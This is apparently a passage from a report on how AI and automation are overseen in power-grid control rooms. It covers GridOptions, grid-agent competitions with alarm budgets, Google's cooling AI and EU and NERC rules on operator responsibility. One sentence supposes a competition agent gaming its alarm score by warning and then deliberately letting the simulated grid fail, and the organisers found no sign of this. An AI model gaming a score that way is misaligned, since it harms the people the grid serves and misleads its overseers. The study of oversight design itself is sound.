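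A smaller collapse that summer falls between the Texan and Iberian cases. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes how a broken wire took a 400-kilovolt line out of service, after which generation in the area dropped unexpectedly. Overloads grew a couple of minutes after the line failed. An overloaded 220-kilovolt line disconnected, which cut the area off from the rest of the grid, and automatic load shedding could not make up the large imbalance. In a couple of minutes, an operator can open a switch they have already decided to open, but can rarely work out why a power station has reduced its output.

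### Automatic restoration after a fault

Faults on local lines happen every day, so they are better for comparing people with machines than blackouts, which are rare and never happen the same way twice. Many distribution companies now use fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR), a smart-grid system that uses line sensors to find a fault, opens the switches on both sides of it and reconnects the remaining customers through neighbouring lines. FLISR can do all of this automatically, or it can work out the switching sequence and wait for an operator to confirm it.

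The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) compares the two modes using data from five American utilities on 266 operations between April 2013 and March 2014. The utilities also supplied estimates of what would have happened without the system.

| | Operator confirmed | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Customers interrupted, estimate without FLISR | 230,388 | 231,799 |
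| Customers interrupted, actual | 148,917 | 104,781 |
| Reduction | 35% | 55% |
| Customer minutes lost, estimate without FLISR | 15.0 million | 20.7 million |
| Customer minutes lost, actual | 7.9 million | 9.8 million |
| Reduction | 47% | 53% |

Automatic switching typically took less than a minute, while switching that waited for an operator could take five minutes or more. Automatic switching looks far better when measured by the number of customers interrupted, but only slightly better when measured by the minutes they went without power. The main reason is probably that the industry counts an interruption only if it lasts at least five minutes.

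In a hypothetical example, a fault cuts off 1,000 customers for 90 minutes, but the system can reconnect 600 of them sooner. If it reconnects them automatically after one minute, only the other 400 count as interrupted, a reduction of 60 per cent. If waiting for an operator's confirmation delays this to six minutes, all 1,000 count and there is no reduction. Yet the total minutes without power fall by 59 per cent with automatic reconnection and by 56 per cent with confirmation. The five-minute delay matters to the 600 customers, but much less than one would think from the count of interruptions.

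The comparison is also unfair because the table largely compares companies with different networks, equipment and weather. CenterPoint, in Houston, required an operator's confirmation. Duke, Southern and the Pepco companies switched automatically, and NSTAR, in Massachusetts, moved from confirmation to full automation during 2013. The Pepco companies had deliberately installed their systems on their worst-performing lines. Dividing the estimated minutes by the estimated customers shows that, without FLISR, the average interruption would have lasted about 65 minutes in the operator-confirmed group and 89 in the automatic one, so the outages themselves differed.

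NSTAR could have provided a better test, because it ran all 166 of its switching schemes with operator confirmation before letting them act alone, but the Department of Energy does not give separate results for the two periods. Its tables also omit wrong or dangerous switching, such as reconnecting a line that a repair crew is working on. Preventing such switching is a major purpose of operator confirmation, so the figures reflect the delay it causes without its safety benefit.

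These results are more than a decade old and do not show how today's systems perform. EPRI has since studied restoration after storms and expects automated systems to improve it in storms from minor to major, but that does not settle whether an operator should confirm each step. The utilities' next plans are some evidence of their own judgement. CenterPoint intended to move to full automation, first on a limited number of lines, once it had enough experience to trust the equipment.

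### Where the boundary falls

Whether a person can act in time depends on how fast the situation is changing, not on whether frequency or voltage is at stake. Operators in Texas controlled a falling frequency by hand because power stations failed over hours, but a sudden loss of a fifth of the supply would have left them two seconds. Spanish operators managed voltage by hand all morning and then had 79 seconds to act. The division between human and automatic control should therefore depend on speed, and the same decision may need both. The operator acts while there is time, and a relay takes over at the last moment when automatic action would still work. The Texas grid had this arrangement, but its relays would have left the slow decline between 59.4 and 59.3 hertz entirely to operators.

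A grid company also has to choose which human response time to use in the test. Suppose operators relieve a certain overload in 7 minutes on average but need 16 minutes one time in twenty, when a second alarm or a long telephone call delays them. If the limit is 15 minutes, the line stays overloaded too long in 5 per cent of cases, even though the average is well within the limit. This may be acceptable for a line that can bear a few extra minutes, but not for a failure that spreads.

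The time people have to make a decision depends partly on the company's own choices. Spain permitted voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its main grid, compared with 420 in most of Europe, and some generators were allowed to disconnect above 435. That left almost no margin between the highest permitted voltage and a mass disconnection. With a lower limit or more reactive power in reserve, the same disturbance would have taken longer to become dangerous. Such margins cost money, but they can give people time to make a decision that would otherwise have to be automatic.

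The automatic devices that would have helped in Ohio or Spain follow fixed, testable rules, so this evidence does not justify handing redispatch or the choice of switching plans to software that devises its own solutions. There is usually enough time for a person to take part in choosing a remedy for an overloaded line, so a company that wants to automate that choice needs a reason other than speed.

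Investigations of blackouts are also a biased sample, because nobody publishes a detailed report when an operator notices a strange reading, telephones a substation and prevents a collapse, or on the thousands of faults that relays clear without incident. The reports can show that a person was too late in one case, but not how often people are in time or how often an automatic replacement would act wrongly. Grid companies could find out much of this from their own records. SCADA logs typically store the time of each alarm and command, so a company can measure how long its operators take to respond, including on the nights when they are slowest.

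## How oversight is built into automated grid control

When a line is overloaded, there is usually time for a person to help choose the remedy, but engineers still have to decide what that person's role should be. In one design, software proposes remedies, and an operator picks one and carries it out. TenneT's operators work this way with GridOptions. In another design, software acts by itself within limits and calls an operator when it predicts that its remedies will fail. Researchers have tested this second kind of software mainly in competitions on simulated grids.

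### How GridOptions finds a plan

TenneT and the software company Artelys built the first version of GridOptions for a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where cheap land has attracted many solar parks and the lines have little spare capacity. The tool searches for a better arrangement of the connections inside substations. Lines in a substation connect to metal bars called busbars, which are normally joined by a switch called a coupler. Opening the coupler splits the substation in two, so the current takes different paths. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* that grid companies underuse these low-cost changes because there are too many possible arrangements for the usual optimisation methods.

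*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version of the tool. It uses TenneT's grid model and forecasts of the next day's generation and demand. Operators check the next day's security in the evening, so they can wait about an hour for an answer. The tool covers nine substations and allows at most three open couplers at a time, which gives 130 ways to choose which substations to split. Each split substation can also divide its lines between the busbars in several ways.

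The full search has five steps:

1. The tool discards arrangements that leave fewer than two lines on a busbar, or in which one failure would cut off part of the network. For the rest, it calculates the load on every line at every time of day, with the grid intact and after each possible failure. It uses the DC approximation, a fast calculation that ignores voltage and reactive power.
2. It keeps the arrangements that stay within the limits for the longest stretches of the day, and adds others for the hours that these cover least well.
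3. It strings arrangements together into plans for the whole day and looks for the plans with the lowest cost.
4. It groups the plans by the substations they use and keeps the best few from each group, about 20 to 30 in all.
5. It recalculates the loads for these plans with a full AC calculation, using the same commercial simulator that TenneT uses in its operations.

The cost in step 3 is a weighted sum over the day, Σ *w*ᵢ · *c*ᵢ, where the weight *w*ᵢ is how much the quantity *c*ᵢ matters. The five quantities are the load on the intact grid, the load after the worst failure, the number of times anything switches, the number of open couplers and the amount of switching at each change.

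In a simplified, invented case, plan A brings the most heavily loaded line to 97 per cent of its limit and needs 2 switching actions, while plan B brings it to 88 per cent and needs 6. If each action adds one point to the load percentage, A totals 99 and B totals 94, so B is better because its total is lower. If each action adds three points, A totals 103 and B totals 106, so A is better. No weighting is right for every operator and every evening, so the tool tries many random weightings and keeps the best plans under each. It also adds the simplest plans, which keep one arrangement all day.

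TenneT first deployed the tool with a fixed shortlist of plans. The whole search took too long to run daily, and it would have given operators unfamiliar plans every evening, each of which they had to understand thoroughly before applying it. The developers drew up the shortlist by running steps 1 to 4 separately on many past days. Each evening, the tool ran only the AC calculation on that list and displayed the results. The developers planned to update the list perhaps once a month, after going through new plans with the operators.

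Using a fixed list of plans gave people two chances to reject a bad one. Operators and engineers could examine each plan without time pressure before it entered the list, much as an engineer chooses a relay's setting in advance. The operator on shift then judged whether the plan suited the next day's forecast. But a fixed list may not contain the best plan for an unusual day.

### What the operator sees and does

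The main screen is a table with the plans as rows and the hours of the day as columns. For each hour it shows the highest load on any line, both with the grid intact and after the worst failure. It also shows the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark loads above the warning thresholds. The default plan keeps all couplers closed, which operators prefer if the grid allows it. Viebahn and colleagues show one day when the default plan had many overloaded hours, and an alternative that switched two substations in the morning removed nearly all of them.

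For *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (2025), Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues recorded three operators using the tool and divided their work into 20 steps. An operator chooses the day and the version of the data, looks at the default plan, and finds the overloaded hours and then the overloaded lines. The operator then brings up the other plans, picks the most promising one and checks its loads in the same detail. Last, the operator opens a drawing of each substation that shows exactly which switches to move. Operators sometimes skipped the drawing because they already knew the switching actions.

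GridOptions cannot operate a switch. After choosing a plan, the operator has to organise the switching with colleagues in the control room, in substations or at other companies, partly by telephone. If the operator closes the dashboard without choosing one, the grid stays as it is.

TenneT's developers report that simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent, enough to bring a line at 108 per cent back within its limit. They also found an improvement over the plans operators usually consider. These are the developers' own figures, and they left the detailed analysis of many congested days for a later article.

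### Why operators may need to answer back

GridOptions only suggests plans, so it falls under "AI-assisted full human control" in the framework of Leyli-abadi and colleagues. They would consider the two modes that let the AI act, joint decision-making and full AI-based control, only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable. They don't specify how much evidence would be enough, so changing modes would remain a matter of judgement. GridOptions still lacks an estimate of how uncertain its results are.

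In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) call for two-way communication between GridOptions and the operator. At present, information flows only from the tool to the operator. For example, if a repair crew will be working at one of the nine substations tomorrow, the operator can reject every plan that switches that substation, but cannot ask the tool for the best plan that does not switch it.

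One scenario in Koster and colleagues' design begins with congestion forecast for later the same day. The operator notices that most of the effective plans arrange one substation in the same way, fixes that arrangement, and asks the tool for the best change at a second substation. The operator then looks at the remaining overloads and repeats the process. Once the plan is good enough, the tool reruns the calculation with each new forecast and alerts the operator if the plan becomes less effective.

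Earlier experiments on automation failures give some reason to expect two-way communication to help, since people tended to cope better after a breakdown if they had still been choosing some of the actions themselves. But Koster and colleagues present a prototype interface based on two sessions in TenneT's control room and do not report a test of it. Each round of communication also takes time, and an operator who commits to the wrong substation at the start may rule out the best plan without ever seeing it.

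### An agent with a limited number of alarms

The French grid company RTE launched the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions in 2019. Entrants submit an agent, a program that controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps. *Learning to run a power network with trust* covers the 2021 edition, in which each test lasted a simulated week and ended early if any customers lost power. The agent could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions and change the output of power stations. About once a day, an automated opponent disconnected a line for two to eight hours without warning.

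The agent also had to warn an imaginary operator when it was about to lose control, and indicate which of three areas was in trouble. An agent that raised alarms constantly would always have warned in time, so the organisers gave each agent a budget that represented the operator's attention. If *α*(*t*) is the budget at step *t*, then

*α*(*t* + 1) = *α*(*t*) − 1 if the agent raises an alarm, and

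*α*(*t* + 1) = min(3, *α*(*t*) + 1.5/288) if it does not.

An agent can raise an alarm only when its budget is at least 1. The budget grows by 1.5 over a day's 288 steps, so it takes 16 hours to recover from each alarm. A full budget allows three alarms in a row.

The alarm score for a week is 100 if there is no blackout. If there is one, only alarms raised between 60 and 10 minutes beforehand count. Earlier alarms are too vague, and later ones leave an operator no time to study the problem. An alarm raised *m* minutes before the blackout scores

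100 · *F* · [1 − ((35 − *m*) / 25)²],

where *F* is 1 if the agent named the right area and about 2/3 if it did not. The best alarm counts. A blackout without a valid alarm scores −200. The competition paper prints this formula without the square, but the scores in its results fit the squared version. The code of Grid2Op, the simulation package behind the competition, also squares the term.

In a simulated week in January, for example, the winning agent kept the grid running for almost seven days, until a blackout 95 minutes before the end. It had raised an alarm 20 minutes before the blackout, 15 minutes later than the ideal. The time term is 1 − (15/25)² = 0.64, which gives 64 points, and the reduction for the area leaves 42.7. The same alarm 35 minutes before the blackout would have scored 66.7, or 100 with the right area. At 10 minutes before, it would not have counted, and the score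 would have been −200. If the agent's budget was at its average of 2.5, the alarm reduced it to 1.5, enough for one more alarm.

The alarm score made up 30 per cent of the total, and an operating score, based on the cost of running the grid, including blackouts, made up the other 70. The operating score was essential because a perfectly timed alarm earned the same 100 alarm points as avoiding the blackout. An agent could in theory have raised an alarm and then deliberately let the grid fail, but the organisers found no sign of this.

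### What the alarms achieved

| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Average attention budget | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
| Control actions per week | 23.5 | 26.5 |

The winner used a neural network to predict the effect of up to four successive actions, and raised an alarm only if it found no sequence that would remove the overload. The runner-up was quicker to raise an alarm when it met an overload, and more often had no alarm budget left when it needed it. Even so, the winner gave no valid warning of three of its eight blackouts. In each case, its best alarm came 10 minutes before the blackout. Blackouts without a valid warning often came soon after the opponent had disconnected a high-voltage line, which left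 little time to warn anyone.

The agents were worse at locating the trouble. Only one of the nine valid alarms earned full marks for its area. In Grid2Op's version of the rule, an alarm that names more than one area also loses the bonus, so some of the other eight may have been vague rather than wrong. In a real control room, either mistake would use up part of the operator's 35 minutes.

The organisers also found that better agents can be harder to equip with alarms. They gave the same simple alarm rule to an agent that did nothing and to an expert agent that tried to fix problems. The rule gave valid warning in 14 of 24 scenarios for the passive agent, but in only 10 for the expert one. A rule that also simulated the loss of further lines raised these figures to 21 for the passive agent and 13 for the expert. When an agent does nothing, an overload on a weakened grid nearly always leads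 to a blackout, but a competent agent solves the easy problems. A simple rule therefore raises unnecessary alarms about those problems and misses the complicated failures that remain.

No operator received any of these alarms, and the simulated grid did not change when an agent raised one. The competition therefore measured whether agents could predict their own failures, but not whether a person could have prevented the blackout. The attention budget was also assumed rather than measured on real operators, and it refilled at the same rate during an attack as on a quiet night.

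The 2023 competition used a larger grid and a different rule, which required agents to raise an alert if they could not handle the loss of a particular line within the next hour. In Grid2Op's scoring for this feature, an agent loses points for a false alarm, meaning that it raises an alert before an attack and then survives. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by the winner, Artelys, reports an alert score of 61 for its agent and 49 for the runner-up. The two were almost equal at running the grid. Artelys has an interest in presenting its agent well, but its white paper also reports that the agent's score fell by about 7 per cent when the organisers moved it to a more realistic simulator. Retraining recovered only about a third of the loss.

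### Simulator checks

Both designs test an action in a simulator before anyone carries it out. In GridOptions, the AC calculation in step 5 can expose errors that the faster DC calculation introduced. Artelys's agent simulates each action before using it, as did the two best agents of 2021. This suggests simulation is useful, but neither TenneT nor the competition organisers have published a comparison with and without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

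A simulator check tests a plan against the forecast grid, so it can't catch errors in the forecast itself. Steps 1 and 5 of GridOptions use the same forecasts, so a plan that depends on forecast sunshine will pass the AC calculation even if the sunshine doesn't come. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the data usually contain errors, and suggest testing plans afterwards against snapshots of the real grid. The search in the first version also does not optimise for voltage, and the Iberian blackout showed that voltage can be the limit that matters.

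Another difficulty is that conventional simulation becomes too slow for checks in near real time as wind and solar power grow and operators have to analyse many more scenarios. *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (Leyli-abadi, Picault and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to speed up grid simulations with machine learning. A learned simulator is well suited to screening many options. If it also made the final check, however, the company would be testing one learned model with another, and would need to know how often both make the same mistake.

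### Hard limits

Designers also put limits outside the learned model, where training can't change them. In the 2021 competition, an agent could rearrange only one substation at a time and could not act on the same equipment more than once in 15 minutes. Van der Sar and colleagues list activation thresholds among the rule-based parts of grid agents. These thresholds keep the agent from acting until the load on some line passes a set level, which prevents unnecessary switching.

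Some limits come from operators' objections. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed operators possible grid arrangements and asked whether they would use them and, if not, why not. They then turned the answers into rules for the software. This takes little effort, captures knowledge that no data set contains, and saves operators from rejecting the same kind of plan every evening. But operators may refuse an arrangement because it is dangerous or only because it is unfamiliar. If developers turn both reasons into hard limits, the tool will never show operators a good but unfamiliar plan.

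The RAND simulation is still the best evidence that limits keep errors contained, but its model had no power lines, so a grid company can learn little from it about where to set its limits.

### A safe fallback

A grid can't stop safely, so its fallback has to be a familiar way of running. For GridOptions, the fallback is to run with all couplers closed or to use a plan operators already knew. Operators would lose the tool's suggestions but keep all their control over the grid.

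Software that acts by itself needs a way to undo its actions while it is running. Artelys built a separate module that returns substations, lines and power stations to their original settings whenever the grid is calm. It can also undo old changes in one part of the grid while the rest of the agent deals with a problem elsewhere. Without such a module, the 2021 runner-up carried out a long series of actions in the same January week that took the grid far from its normal arrangement. It had already used its last alarm, more than an hour before the blackout.

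But the grid's normal layout may be overloaded when a line is out of service, and returning to it takes several switching steps. An operator who takes over partway through also inherits a layout they did not create, so the fallback depends on how well practiced they are at manual control.

### Automation that varies with conditions

Adaptive automation changes what the machine does, or how it involves the operator, as conditions change. A forecast for tomorrow is less certain than a failure that has just happened, but it leaves much more time to think, so Koster and colleagues designed a different way of working for each time scale.

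| | Day ahead | Later the same day | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | High | Medium | Low |
| Time pressure | Low | Medium | High |
| Operator's part | Compare forecasts, delay commitment | Set priorities, refine a set of plans | Narrow the search, adopt one plan |
| AI's part | Test plans against several forecasts | Recalculate after each change | Search quickly within the operator's limits |

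In the real-time case, a line has just failed. The operator tells the tool to search only one region and finish within five minutes, then chooses from the results. If a grid company has to relieve the line within 15 minutes, the search leaves ten minutes for everything else, which may not be enough for redispatch.

In all three cases, the operator still makes the decision, and only the exchange between operator and system changes. A more ambitious system could take over decisions when the operator is busy and hand them back later. That would relieve the operator when the workload is highest, but the operator would also have to know at all times who controls what. Confusion of this kind may have caused the Airbus crash near Strasbourg. PJM's line-rating software avoids some of it because an operator chooses the mode. There is no comparable evidence from a grid control room on systems that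 change modes by themselves.

### When explanations help

GridOptions explains a plan mainly by showing its consequences. The operator can see which lines would be overloaded at which hour and compare this with the other plans. This approach, which researchers call "evaluative AI", suits grid operators because they can judge whether a line loaded to 97 per cent is acceptable without understanding a shortest-path algorithm.

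TenneT's operators found the tool easy to use. But it made no poor suggestions during the test by Viebahn and colleagues, so the test can't show whether the display would help an operator recognise one.

Explanations fail when they take longer to understand than the problem, as in the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory pilot, or when they contain the same errors as the advice. If GridOptions works from a bad forecast, its table of loads will be as wrong as the plan and will look just as precise.

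Evidence from other fields is also discouraging. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in how well people and AI performed together when the AI explained itself and when it did not. Most of the experiments did not study expert operators, and a good explanation of a switching plan may help more than the average explanation in those experiments. But a grid company should test whether its explanations help operators reject bad plans, because operators can like an explanation that does not improve their decisions.

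### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Google first used similar software to give advice and later gave it direct control. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind used neural networks to recommend settings for the cooling equipment in a data centre. Google reported that this cut cooling energy use by up to 40 per cent. Staff still had to judge each recommendation and make the changes themselves, and they told the developers that this took too much effort and supervision.

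By 2018, the software was directly controlling cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes, it collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chose the best combination that met its safety constraints. It left out actions whose effects it could not predict with enough confidence. It then checked its choice against limits the operators had written, and the local control system checked the instructions again before carrying them out. Operators could end AI control at any time, and the equipment would return to its ordinary rules.

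Operators had thus moved from in the loop to on the loop. Google reported that energy savings grew from about 12 per cent at the start to about 30 per cent some months later, even though it had deliberately kept the software within a narrow range. These are company figures and may not apply elsewhere. In later trials at two commercial facilities, DeepMind and its partner reported savings of about 9 and 13 per cent.

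Google's cooling software combined most of the safeguards that grid researchers propose, and operators' experience with the advisory version led to the automatic one. A grid company could move from advice to automatic control in the same way for a narrow task, such as voltage control at one substation. Switching across a region would be harder. Google could return to ordinary cooling rules that were known to work, and it bore most of the consequences of a mistake itself, whereas a bad switching plan could black out customers who had no say in the decision.

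### What runs live in 2026

Most automation in grid control rooms in 2026 follows fixed rules or conventional calculations. Tools that use AI to choose remedies are rare, and the one documented example only gives advice.

| System | Status | What it may do by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Relays, frequency controllers, remedial action schemes | Live | Act |
| Line-rating software at PJM | Live | Put new ratings into use, unless an operator selects manual mode |
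| Automatic restoration after local faults | Live at some DSOs | Switch, or wait for confirmation, depending on the company |
| GridOptions at TenneT | Live | Propose plans |
| Two-way version designed by Koster and colleagues | Prototype | Propose and revise plans |
| Competition agents | Simulation only | Act on a simulated grid |

In 2025, Leyli-abadi and colleagues wrote that the use of AI-based decision support in TSO control rooms was "still in its infancy". Koster and colleagues, in a paper revised in late 2025 and published in April 2026, describe GridOptions as deployed but still limited to one-way assistance. TenneT's eight senior operators used it in the 2025 user test.

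Newer methods are getting closer to use on real grids. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at TenneT or Artelys, developed two further ways to plan a day's switching in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) tests a search method on operational data from European grids. Each test covers a single moment of a past day, and the results differ greatly between moments. An operator needs a plan that holds for hours, so good results at single moments are only a first step towards live use.

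Nearly all of this published evidence comes from grid companies in north-western Europe and their research partners. Other companies may use AI tools they have not described publicly. But a learned system that switches a transmission grid without an operator's approval would be a major change from anything in these accounts, and the competition's organisers did not expect grid companies to deploy one soon.

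## Who answers for the decision: responsibility and the law

When software proposes a switching plan and an operator carries it out, the log records the operator's decision. If a blackout follows, people may hold the operator responsible in three senses. The operator may have caused the blackout, meaning it would not have happened if they had acted differently. They may be answerable for it, meaning they have to explain and justify what they did. Or they may be legally liable, meaning a court or regulator can make them pay, withdraw their licence or punish them.

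Different people often bear these three kinds of responsibility. Suppose a bad forecast makes a dangerous plan look safe, the operator approves it, and an overload follows. The forecast was the main cause, the operator has to explain the approval, and customers who can claim compensation will normally claim it from the company. Dividing responsibility this way is acceptable, but it becomes unfair when someone has to answer or pay for an outcome they could hardly influence.

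### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, but that this protects the technology and harms the operator.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble.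 The operators made the accident worse, but so did the people who gave them misleading instruments, who received less of the blame.

In aviation, the rules themselves can produce this result. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flight the automation controls. According to Elish, an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. So when a handover goes wrong, as on Air France 447, the autopilot has still met the standard, and the failure can only be the pilot's.

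Elish writes about public blame in the United States, not legal liability, but one of her cases later ended in a conviction. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some blame because watching the road was her job, but the company had relied on prolonged monitoring, which people do badly.

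Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was held at fault. The technicians could not have known anything was wrong, and investigators had months to find the cause before the accidents became public. A blackout is more like Three Mile Island, because it is sudden, public and happens while someone is on duty. Even so, the official investigators of the 2003 blackout mainly faulted FirstEnergy as a company. Elish shows how blame can shift to an operator, but her cases are too few to show how often it does.

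### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to what a human-machine system does. They ask how much uncertainty about the system's action remains once the machine's part is known. Uncertainty here is Shannon entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* · log₂ *p*,

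where *p* is the probability of each possible result. Entropy is 0 when the result is certain and 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. The person's share of responsibility is

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁ … *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / *H*(*Z*),

where *Z* is the action the system takes. The *Y* terms stand for the information the machine gathers, its analysis and the action it selects. The vertical bar means "given", so the numerator is the uncertainty that remains when all of these are known. If the machine only gives advice *Y* and the person makes the final choice *X*, the formula becomes

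Resp(*Z*) = [*H*(*X*, *Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] / *H*(*X*).

Consider an invented operator who follows a tool's advice 98 per cent of the time over 1,000 decisions:

| | Operator switches | Operator changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends switching | 196 | 4 |
| Tool recommends no change | 16 | 784 |

The joint entropy *H*(*X*, *Y*) is 0.863 bits, *H*(*Y*) is 0.722 and *H*(*X*) is 0.745. The operator's share is (0.863 − 0.722) / 0.745, or about 0.19. The operator has the final say in all 1,000 decisions and must answer for each one, but contributes about a fifth of what determines the action. The share would fall to 0.03 if the operator followed the advice 99.8 per cent of the time, and would be 0.57 if they followed it 90 per cent of the time.

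A high share does not mean good judgement. An operator who ignored the tool and tossed a coin would score 1, and one who carefully checked every plan and always agreed would score 0. Because the measure is an average over many decisions, it also can't show who was responsible for a particular blackout. Douer and Meyer intend it mainly for comparing designs before anyone uses them.

One study calculated a person's share of responsibility in a simplified weapon system, where the person and a machine each try to tell targets from harmless objects. The person's share fell below 20 per cent when the machine was more than twice as good at this as the person, and was close to zero when it was three times as good. If the two were equally good and both fairly accurate, the share was 40 to 60 per cent. It also rose when the person and the machine's designers disagreed about which errors were worse,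 because the person then had a reason to overrule the machine.

These results assume a perfectly rational person who knows exactly how reliable the machine is. They also leave out time, which is why being in the loop and being on the loop can produce the same score. A follow-up, *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), still describes itself as a proof of concept. Even so, the model is a reason for a grid company to give its operators information the software lacks. Without that information, a rational operator has less reason to overrule the software as it improves.

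### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on providers, the companies that develop AI systems, and deployers, the companies that use them. Its oversight rule, given in consolidated form in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design systems classed as high-risk so that people can effectively oversee them. The rule lists five things that the person overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column gives examples of what each could mean in a grid control room.

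| What the person must be able to do | Possible meaning for a grid operator |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know which grid conditions the software's model leaves out |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Know how often the software is wrong and how often colleagues miss it |
| Interpret the output correctly | See which forecast a plan depends on |
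| Decline to use the output, override it or reverse it | Have another remedy ready |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Take over without leaving a switching sequence half finished |

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, so a system with an operator on the loop could comply. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

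Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The two articles cover most of what an operator needs for effective control, but they set no minimum time for a decision and no standard for how many errors the operator should catch. Being aware of automation bias doesn't prevent it. On a grid, a "safe state" has to mean that the AI stops while the grid keeps running.

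None of this binds grid companies yet. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, amended the Act in July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the oversight rule now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

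### Which grid software counts as high-risk

Annex III of the EU AI Act covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. To count as AI, a system must infer from its input how to produce an output. An ordinary protection relay only compares a current with a fixed setting, so it falls outside the Act even though it acts without human intervention.

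The original definition of a safety component included anything that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus narrowed this definition. A system now has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Systems used only for performance, efficiency or convenience do not qualify.

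The Commission's draft guidelines add another condition, which the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* describes. The company using the system must be one that its country has officially identified as a critical entity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, also from a law firm, calls the combined conditions "a narrow gateway". The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples:

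| Use of AI on an electricity grid | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Cameras, radar or drones that protect a site's perimeter | Yes |
| Detecting anomalies in operating data to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Detecting anomalies in operating data for an operator to check | No |
| Warning the control room of an outage so that the operator can switch loads | No |
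| Forecasting demand | No |
| Forecasting imbalances every 15 minutes | No |

The two kinds of anomaly detection are almost the same, since both give an operator information for a decision. TenneT's GridOptions might or might not be exempt. Its plans change how power is distributed over the lines, but it only adds to the operator's options, and the draft exempts the outage warning for that reason.

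That reasoning is partly circular. The draft exempts some tools because an operator makes the decision, but the exemption removes the duty to ensure that the operator can oversee the tool. The exemption would make sense if operators reliably caught bad advice without that duty, but there is very little evidence about how often they do.

The exemptions have a practical purpose. Eurelectric, which represents Europe's electricity industry, asked the Commission to leave out supportive algorithms, arguing that a broad definition would add paperwork without improving safety. That is reasonable for a demand forecast with separate safety systems. Other stakeholders and researchers cited by the Florence School of Regulation think the original definition was already too narrow. The Commission expects to finish the guidelines by the end of 2026.

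The Act also does not settle who pays after a failure. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and can make a manufacturer liable without proof of fault, but it does not cover, for example, damage that faulty AI causes to the network itself. For that, the grid company has to rely on national law, which differs from country to country.

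### Certified operators on the North American grid

North American rules focus on the individual operator. NERC's standard PER-003 requires grid companies to staff their real-time operating positions with NERC-certified operators. An uncertified person may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for it. The EU's guideline on transmission system operation similarly requires transmission system operators to train and certify the employees who run the grid in real time.

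Another NERC standard, TOP-001, requires the company that runs a transmission grid to keep it reliable, either by acting itself or by giving operating instructions to others. Power stations and distribution companies must obey these instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would break safety, equipment or legal requirements. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, so software apparently cannot issue one on its own. The standard also requires companies to give their operators authority to approve planned outages of monitoring and control equipment, because otherwise someone else could switch off the instruments they need to supervise the grid.

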